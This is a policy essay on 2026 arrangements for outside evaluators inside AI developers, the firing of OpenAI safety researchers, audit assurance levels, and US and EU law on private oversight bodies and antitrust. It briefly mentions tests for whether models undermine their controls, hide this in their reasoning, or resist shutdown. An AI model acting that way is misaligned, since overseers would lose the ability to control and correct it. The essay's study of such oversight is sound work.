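On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match him, and OpenAI said within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, which called for independent evaluation without specifying how it should work.

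Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter: control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

In private negotiations, the companies offered less than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would further reduce the already small supply of evaluators.

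Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it asked only for confidential information to be redacted, not for approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator with access to several leading developers is an obvious target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

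The details a company wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones that show why the model is risky. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

During these negotiations OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote on 8 October that the company had dismissed him the week before because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for repeatedly warning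 that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dismissed researchers said in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that their dismissal had made former colleagues less willing to speak openly.

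OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes them as insisting that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They added that many OpenAI researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations, and that the company was finalising contracts with assessors.

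The public evidence cannot settle who is right. OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, and the researchers have an interest in having their version believed. Zvi Mowshowitz observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. But he also points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI neither claimed nor denied that it had told the three what the further breach was.

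Even if OpenAI was justified, the episode probably made evaluators' work harder. Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records matter and what the official documents leave out. An engineer who has seen a colleague lose his job after working with METR may decide to answer only the question asked. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help, because honest employees would know which conversations were safe.

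### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, a week after Korbak's post, Anthropic announced the terms for METR's team of six. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

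Anthropic does not give the embedded evaluators access to customer data, legally privileged material or the internal design (architecture) of its models. The last exclusion matters most for research. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. According to the article, Anthropic still generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

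Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports and can require only narrow redactions. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

- An evaluator in the lowest tier does a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
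- The middle tier offers more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public.
- The top tier adds access like an employee's.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. This gradual approach lets trust build, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid offending the company that decides whether to expand its access and rights.

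Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that large banks get teams of rotating examiners, whereas six people at an AI developer would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, so a bank cannot replace them with a team it prefers.

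### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed the agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. The agreement with Apollo is the most detailed. Apollo's researchers will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened in internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it.

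Apollo can see OpenAI's relevant training code and data, records of the models' reasoning and rewards during training, and intermediate versions of the models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides who is authorised. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports.

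Employees' statements are also difficult to publish. Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to an Apollo statement quoted by thezvi. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it concerned an ignored warning.

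The other three agreements are narrower or less clearly audits:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro.
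- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Goodfire's independence is the hardest to assess. Thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence, but it is still awkward for an auditor to evaluate a company that might buy it.

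#### Objections and replies

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said such conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

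OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose for their importance to the safety claims under review. OpenAI also cited its procedure for confirming what assessors learn informally and said it expected its relationships with them to deepen.

Ahmad's argument has some merit, because a team that wants to know whether a particular training run encouraged deception may learn more from that run's records than from months of office conversation. But the argument assumes that OpenAI has chosen the right claims. An evaluator who can read only what bears on an agreed question is unlikely to discover that another question matters more.

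Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment needs access equal to an employee's, including records that a developer might want to hide, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, says, for example, that a model may do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down because its developer trained it for that test, and that only the training records would show this. Apollo regards its pilot as a first step towards broader rights.

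### How the arrangements compare

The table covers the main arrangements of 2026. OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer its assessors payment, but it is unclear which of the new assessors accepted it.

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | Scope | Duration | Staff contact | Payment | Redaction and right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot | METR ran it and developers opted in | Internal AI agents at four companies | One-month assessment window | Staff helped to run the process | None | Companies controlled their own information but could not block the report |
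| Hugging Face review | OpenAI | One incident | Six days on site | OpenAI supplied a main technical contact | None | OpenAI redacted, and the report flagged important removals |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI | One internal system | Three weeks | Some technical staff | None to METR | Broad summary only, and no independent disclosure of redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | From October 2026 | Much like a colleague's | None | No veto, and METR can criticise redactions |
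| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI authorises | Unclear | Two reports, and Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Publishes some findings after redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | One large training run, with monitoring to follow | Unclear | Unclear | None | Publishes after redaction |
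| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Publishes after redaction |

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can justify. At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information, and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At Level 2, they see more, rely less on the company's word and consider the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 assume progressively less trust. At Level 4, checking is continuous and should catch even deliberate deception by the company. The paper recommends Level 1 as a starting point for advanced developers in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

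By these definitions, the government tests and most of the private tests before 2026 reached Level 1 at best. METR's pilot had the breadth of Level 2 because it covered how whole companies used AI, but it relied heavily on information the companies supplied. The Hugging Face review and the monitoring pilot were closer to Level 1, since both were short and each covered a single incident or system.

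METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the best candidate for Level 2. The evaluators can investigate on their own and ask staff about what they find, so they depend much less on documents the company has prepared. The arrangement falls well short of Level 4 because six people who normally cannot see the model's architecture could not rule out deliberate concealment.

Apollo's access to training records goes deeper than a typical Level 1 audit, but its work falls short of Level 2 because it relies on agreed claims and authorised interviewees. METR's work at OpenAI probably belongs at Level 1 because it starts with a single training run. There is too little detail to grade Transluce's work. Grading Goodfire's work would be misleading because it is mostly research help.

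### Who gets in, and what happens if a developer breaks its word

Access improved considerably within a year. In November 2025 OpenAI required its assessors to get approval before publishing anything. By November 2026 it had agreed to let Apollo publish unfavourable findings and describe the effect of redactions. Anthropic went further with METR, although no law required either company to grant such access.

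Several things changed at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The Hugging Face attack frightened people, and Anthropic's promise put pressure on OpenAI to match it. Once both chief executives had promised to admit evaluators, the evaluators also had some bargaining power because there were few credible teams. That may help explain why Anthropic softened its position in early October, shortly before it announced METR's terms.

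Developers still decide which outside evaluators get access. Anthropic and OpenAI selected all their embedded evaluators, and even in METR's spring pilot, each company chose whether to take part.

The main penalty for breaking a promise is still bad publicity. In the compliance condition, the chance of that penalty may be quite high, because these evaluators can now speak publicly, but the penalty is small. When researchers complained in November that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise, OpenAI could answer that the relationships would deepen over time.

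Even this penalty works only if evaluators are willing to use it. METR softened some of its language in the spring to protect its relationships, and its investigators worried in August about scaring developers away. This pressure would remain even if someone other than the developer paid evaluators, since METR feels it despite taking no money for this work.

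## What the law lets a private body decide

A developer that breaks its promises to evaluators now risks little more than bad publicity, but a contract could add a financial penalty. An allocating body could ask developers to sign a membership agreement that requires them to admit the evaluators it assigns. The body would need a statute to bind a developer that refused to sign, and American courts limit how much public power a statute can give a private organisation. Antitrust law is also a problem, because the body's members would be competitors making decisions together.

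### What a developer can sign away

A membership agreement can be a contract if each side promises the other something. The body might offer a certificate and a pool of vetted evaluators, and the developer might promise to admit an assigned evaluator within 30 days, open certain records and accept publication of the findings. A chief executive's public pledge is usually not a contract, because nobody has given the company anything in return for it.

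If a member broke its promise, an American court would normally award money instead of ordering the company to keep it. Judges are especially reluctant to order something they would have to supervise for months, such as cooperation between a company and evaluators in its offices. The agreement would therefore need a quick way to settle disputes and a penalty fixed in advance.

In arbitration, the parties agree that a private arbitrator, who might be an expert on AI, will decide their disputes. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, US courts enforce the arbitrator's decision despite ordinary legal mistakes, unless they find a serious defect, such as corruption, evident bias or an arbitrator who exceeded the powers in the contract. Most countries have also signed a treaty under which their courts enforce arbitrators' decisions from abroad. An arbitration clause would protect a body from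 some of the litigation that paralysed AFRINIC, but a court could still issue temporary orders, and the clause would not bind consumers who sued the body's members, because they would not have agreed to it.

A fixed penalty is harder to arrange. American courts enforce agreed damages if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be difficult to prove, but not if it is meant mainly to frighten the other side into performing. In the earlier illustration, the racing developer gained 30 from defiance and valued staying in at 5, so agreed damages would have to be at least 25 to make it obey without a backer. But if the developer turned an evaluator away, the body might lose only 1 in fees and wasted preparation. Most of the harm would fall on the public, which is not a party to the contract, so a court might well refuse to award the 25.

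English courts are more tolerant. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver overstayed a car park's two-hour free limit by almost an hour and refused to pay an £85 charge. The operator had lost nothing directly, but the UK Supreme Court held that it had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces and that the charge was not out of proportion to that interest. The court also said judges should usually respect what well-advised parties of similar bargaining power have agreed. An allocating body could write its agreement under English law and argue that it has a similar interest in members accepting its assignments.

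A developer that joins can usually leave, however. Courts tend to read a contract without an end date as one that either side can end after reasonable notice, and few company boards would sign a contract they could never leave. A one-year notice period would help, because the developer would still have to admit evaluators during that year. But a developer that expected trouble over a model due in 18 months could give notice now and leave before the model's release.

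American racehorse owners and trainers also sign an agreement with a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. But federal law makes signing a condition of taking part in the races the Authority covers, as the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). Anyone who leaves must give up those races. The agreement therefore binds people much more strongly than an ordinary contract, which is also why they have spent years challenging the Authority in court.

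### When a private body uses public power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts allow a private organisation to exercise federal power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. The reasoning is that voters can hold an agency to account, at least indirectly, but cannot remove the directors of a private company.

The Sixth Circuit traces the rule to two coal laws. The first let coal producers set wages and control their competitors' businesses, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1936 as "delegation in its most obnoxious form". Congress then gave a federal commission the power to approve, reject or change what the producers proposed, and the Supreme Court upheld the revised law in 1940.

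The Supreme Court returned to the question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects fees from telecommunications companies for a fund that subsidises service in poor and rural areas, and a private corporation helps run the fund. The court upheld this arrangement because the corporation had to follow the FCC's rules and could only make recommendations. Anyone who objected to the corporation's actions could also ask the FCC to review them afresh.

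None of this restricts a body that only enforces promises its members freely made, since it uses no government power. The doctrine matters once a law requires developers to obey the body.

#### Expulsion from the brokerage industry

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the SEC. Its enforcement staff tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track proceeding. Alpine sued, but the trial court refused to stop FINRA, reasoning that the SEC can review all of FINRA's decisions.

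An appeals court in Washington partly disagreed in November 2024. Federal law effectively bans an expelled firm from trading securities, as Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* explains, so FINRA could have put Alpine out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. The court held that expulsion before SEC review probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine. It ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had run out, according to WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority*, but it let the proceeding continue.

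Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority* calls the holding relatively narrow because it concerns only fast-track expulsions. The three judges were divided and did not reach Alpine's main constitutional challenges, as Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) points out. The ruling was also preliminary.

Even so, the reasoning would apply to an allocating body if Congress required every leading developer to be a member. Expulsion would then put a developer out of business, so an agency would probably have to review it first. A developer expelled from a voluntary body would lose its certificate but could keep operating.

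#### The horseracing cases

In 2020, Congress gave the horseracing authority the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which normally deals with competition and consumer protection, was to oversee it. At first, the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the law, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to the authority's rules on horseshoes, for example, the FTC replied that it could not question the authority's views.

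The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, struck the law down in 2022 for this reason. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits all accepted that this solved the problem with the rules but disagreed about enforcement. In 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the whole law again that December, and in June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again declared the law's enforcement provisions unconstitutional.

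The authority and its contractors can investigate people, demand records, search property and impose fines without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but the review does not automatically suspend it. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that this review comes too late to put the FTC in charge. He argued by analogy that if a city let private car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and fine them, nobody would say the mayor was enforcing the speed limit just because he reviewed the fines.

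One of Duncan's real examples is a veterinarian who forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The authority's investigators searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge affirmed the decision, and the FTC declined to review it. Other people settle, so the FTC never decides their cases.

The Sixth Circuit acknowledged that enforcement raised a harder question than the rules did. But the challengers had asked it to strike down the law for everybody, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The judges could easily imagine a lawful case, such as one where a camera shows a jockey whipping a horse too often. Nobody needs to search anything, and the FTC can suspend the penalty and decide the matter afresh. The judges added that the FTC could use its power over the rules to restrain overzealous investigators.

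The disagreement therefore rests partly on what the challengers had to prove. Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and in July the Court gave the other side until 28 August to respond, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026).

#### When the agency must, may or cannot review

The cases suggest how courts would treat an allocating body with different amounts of agency oversight.

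| Agency's role | Example | Likely treatment in court |
|---|---|---|
| Must approve a decision before it takes effect | Coal prices under the revised law | Safest, because the agency makes the final decision |
| May review a decision afterwards | Horseracing penalties | Uncertain, because the Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree |
| Cannot review a decision | Wages set by coal producers | Unlawful if a statute compels obedience, but no delegation problem if only a contract does |

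If Congress required developers to admit any evaluator an allocating body assigned and to hand over the records that evaluator requested, the arrangement would closely resemble the horseracing authority's power to search and demand records. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, an agency would probably have to approve the assignment before the evaluator arrived. Under the Sixth Circuit's, it might be enough that the developer could appeal to the agency and the agency could suspend the order.

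Prior approval would be more practical for AI than for horseracing. The horseracing authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026, far too many for the FTC to approve one by one. A body that assigned two evaluators a year to each of five developers would make ten decisions. An official could read all of them, but could also delay or block an evaluator whom a politically favoured developer disliked.

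The transplant network already works somewhat like this, since a hospital can lose its Medicare funding only for breaking a policy that the health secretary has approved. State constitutions also limit the delegation of power to private bodies, so a state that gave such bodies power over AI companies would face similar questions.

### Private certifiers in the European Union

The European Union lets private companies make decisions with serious legal consequences. Manufacturers often need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company, before they can sell products such as pacemakers and lifts. A national authority checks that each body is competent and independent, notifies the European Commission of it and supervises it afterwards. The notified body issues certificates itself and can suspend or withdraw them.

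Officials therefore approve the certifier in advance rather than each certificate. This would probably trouble the Fifth Circuit, but the EU also restricts delegation to private bodies. In *Meroni* (1958), a case about private organisations in Brussels that ran a subsidy scheme for scrap metal, the European Court of Justice held that a European authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not wide discretion over policy. A certifier is more likely to stay within that limit when it applies detailed technical requirements than when it decides how much risk the public should bear.

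Notified bodies still have the auditee-pays problem, because the manufacturer chooses and pays its certifier. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants that secretly used industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but did not inspect the implants or the business records that might have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. By then the EU had tightened its rules, which now require unannounced inspections for medical devices.

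The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies to assess certain high-risk systems, mainly some of those that identify people by their physical characteristics. Notified bodies do not assess the leading developers' general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises itself. An allocating body could be officially designated in a similar way, but it would also need the power to choose which certifier assesses which developer, which the notified-body system does not provide.

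### Why a shared limit may look like a cartel

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may pause its own training at any time, but if five competitors agree to pause, a customer may argue that they conspired to give the public fewer or worse products. Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses.

Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They examine most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Developers would argue that a compute cap should be judged under the rule of reason because it limits an input, not the number of products they sell. But a cap that works will delay new models, so plaintiffs would call it a limit on output.

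Safety is a weak defence for restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against a professional society whose engineers refused to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh this argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. Developers who said their race was too dangerous to continue would be making much the same argument.

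But they may ask Congress together for such an exception. American courts protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the companies want a law that would restrict competition. Five developers can therefore campaign for a compulsory compute limit much more safely than they can agree on a limit among themselves.

Having an independent organisation announce the cap would not necessarily protect the developers. If each developer joined because the others had promised to obey, a court could still find an agreement among competitors. Suppliers could also be sued. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner after tests influenced by competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. A startup could bring a similar claim if an allocating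 body run by its competitors denied it a certificate and cloud companies then denied it chips.

Competitors can also break European law by agreeing to limit technology, even if they never discuss prices. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies had slowed down a technology that protected the public, whereas a compute cap would be meant to protect the public, and European law allows some restrictive agreements whose benefits outweigh their harm.

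Sharing evaluators carries less legal risk than capping compute. Joint testing can save money and give customers better information, and American law treats registered research ventures and standards organisations more leniently. The risk grows if developers also agree on what to pay evaluators or refuse to deal with anyone outside the pool.

#### The doctors who sued the match

In 2002 Paul Jung and other young doctors brought a claim of this kind over the American residency match, suing the Association of American Medical Colleges, the match's operator and many hospitals. Residents often worked 80 hours a week or more, and their pay varied little between hospitals. The plaintiffs argued that the match left an applicant with a single job and no chance to bargain, and that hospitals shared information about pay. Niederle and Roth found similar pay in medical fellowships with and without a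 match, but that finding did not end the case.

In February 2004 the judge dismissed some of the claims but let the central one proceed. Two months later Congress added an exemption to an unrelated law on pensions. Under the exemption, running or joining a residency match did not violate antitrust law, even in cases already in court, and plaintiffs could not use the match as evidence of a conspiracy. The exemption did not permit hospitals to agree on pay. The judge dismissed the case that August, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2006.

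The match had operated for half a century by then, and teaching hospitals had influential supporters in Congress. A new allocating body could not count on getting an exemption so quickly. A similar exemption would also cover only the assignment of evaluators, so developers would need a separate one for a compute cap.

#### The dentists who ran a state board

State governments can protect a body from federal antitrust law, but they have to supervise it. North Carolina's state dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent dozens of letters ordering them and other providers to stop. The FTC accused the board of shutting out competitors, and the board replied that it was immune because it was part of the state.

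In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the dentists, holding that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state has a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the board. The supervisor must review the substance of decisions, since the possibility of review isn't enough. It must also be able to veto or change those decisions, and it can't be a competitor in the same market.

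If a state recognised an allocating body in law but let AI developers fill most of its board, recognition alone would not protect the body when it turned away a new evaluator or limited a rival's compute. A state official would also have to read the decision and take responsibility for it. A body whose board had no ties to developers would be in a better position, but it might have more trouble persuading developers to join.

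### The price of government power

An allocating body that wants to stay independent of government can rely on contracts, but its members can then leave and may have to defend in court any limit they set together. The Justice Department can state that it does not intend to challenge a proposed arrangement, though customers could still sue. A statute could bind every developer and grant an exemption from antitrust law, but it would put officials in charge of the body's most important decisions.

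The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement for national defence. Officials must approve the agreement and oversee the companies' meetings, and the protection covers only what the agreement allows. The government used this procedure during the pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A compute cap might qualify if the president treated it as a matter of national defence, but the government would then decide whether there was a cap.

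Government control can also make a private body legally part of the government. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the horseracing authority was private, so neither the president nor a department head had to appoint its directors. The trial court had stressed that the government neither created the authority nor chose its board. If Congress created an allocating body and let officials appoint most of its directors to keep developers from capturing it, courts might treat it as part of the government. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* goes further, arguing that the rules for federal officers should apply to the directors of any private body that exercises significant federal power.

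The supervising agency may have little independence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* against the laws that protected the heads of agencies such as the FTC from dismissal. In *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, Somin (2026) asks whether agencies that Congress meant to be independent can lawfully continue without that protection. Even if they can, a president who disliked an assignment could now threaten to dismiss the officials who had to approve it.

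## The government backing that AI evaluators have so far

Congress has not given AI evaluators' visits the force of law, which it could do by putting a federal agency in charge of them. Evaluators can rely only on a voluntary accord and a few state laws in the United States, and on the AI Act in the European Union. These differ mainly in how much choice they leave the developer.

### Five degrees of backing

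A developer can still turn away an evaluator that the government merely recognises as competent, for example because the evaluator is known for blunt reports. Recognition may help the evaluator indirectly, since an insurer or a court can rely on the government's opinion of it.

Registration goes a little further by allowing only those on an official list to do audits. This prevents a developer from hiring a friendly but unqualified auditor. However, the developer can still choose the most lenient auditor on the list or not hire one.

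Requiring developers to be audited rules out that last option. It could strengthen evaluators, because they are few and every developer would need one. But it could also attract new firms that compete for business by being lenient, as many of Gujarat's auditors were before the experiment.

If officials assign the evaluator, the developer can't choose among evaluators, but it may still show the assigned one very little. Under a power to compel access, the developer faces a penalty for withholding evidence as well as for refusing access altogether.

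Governments can adopt these powers in a different order. The European Commission can already compel access to models, while no American state yet assigns evaluators.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, according to NPR. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

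The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. The nearest thing to a sanction is ordinary consumer law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers and has punished companies for breaking their published privacy promises. But the agency would have trouble proving a breach of this pledge, because a company could satisfy it with almost any evaluator, for any length of time, on almost any question.

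Evaluators are already short of time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A developer could keep giving evaluators this little time without breaking the accord.

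Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks evaluators need a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they should be.

### California's two lists of auditors

California has gone further than the federal government, but its two new laws regulate auditors without requiring developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them as a compulsory lower tier for all auditors and a voluntary upper tier for those with a state credential.

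SB 813 creates the upper tier. According to its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some private auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO must have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

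An IVO can therefore face consequences for shoddy work, but a developer faces none for refusing to hire one, because the law states that nobody needs an IVO or an audit to develop or run an AI system in California.

The law also keeps the arrangement in which companies pay their own auditors. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. That rules out a bonus for a good report, but an IVO that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

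Payment in kind is harder to classify. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Without the credits, METR might have struggled to read so many transcripts in six days. The agency must consider whether an IVO depends operationally on the company it assesses, so it will have to decide whether help like this counts as dependence.

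#### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, but the exact meaning is unclear. The clause refers to the audit having taken place, not to its findings, so a developer might get some credit even for hiring the most lenient IVO available.

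The original bill would have given evaluators much more government backing. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a developer faces a $1 billion claim and has a 30% chance of losing. A certificate that cut that chance to 15% would be worth $150 million, and a certifier that could withdraw it would have real power over the developer. An audit that cut the chance only to 29% would be worth $10 million. But the stronger version would also have made a careless certifier more dangerous, because people injured by a badly checked model would have had more trouble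 winning compensation.

#### The registry

AB 1405 creates the lower tier. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Covered audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether Anthropic follows its published safety framework would probably count, since state law requires the company to follow it. An open-ended study of whether a model tries to deceive its developer might not count.

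A registered auditor may not audit a company if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not review its own earlier work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also banned taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the legislature dropped that ban. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

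The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed the bill as then drafted. According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, called the registry "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and warned that it could encourage audits of doubtful quality. A supporter replied that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts. The comparison is partly fair, but financial auditors check companies against detailed accounting rules, which AI auditors mostly lack.

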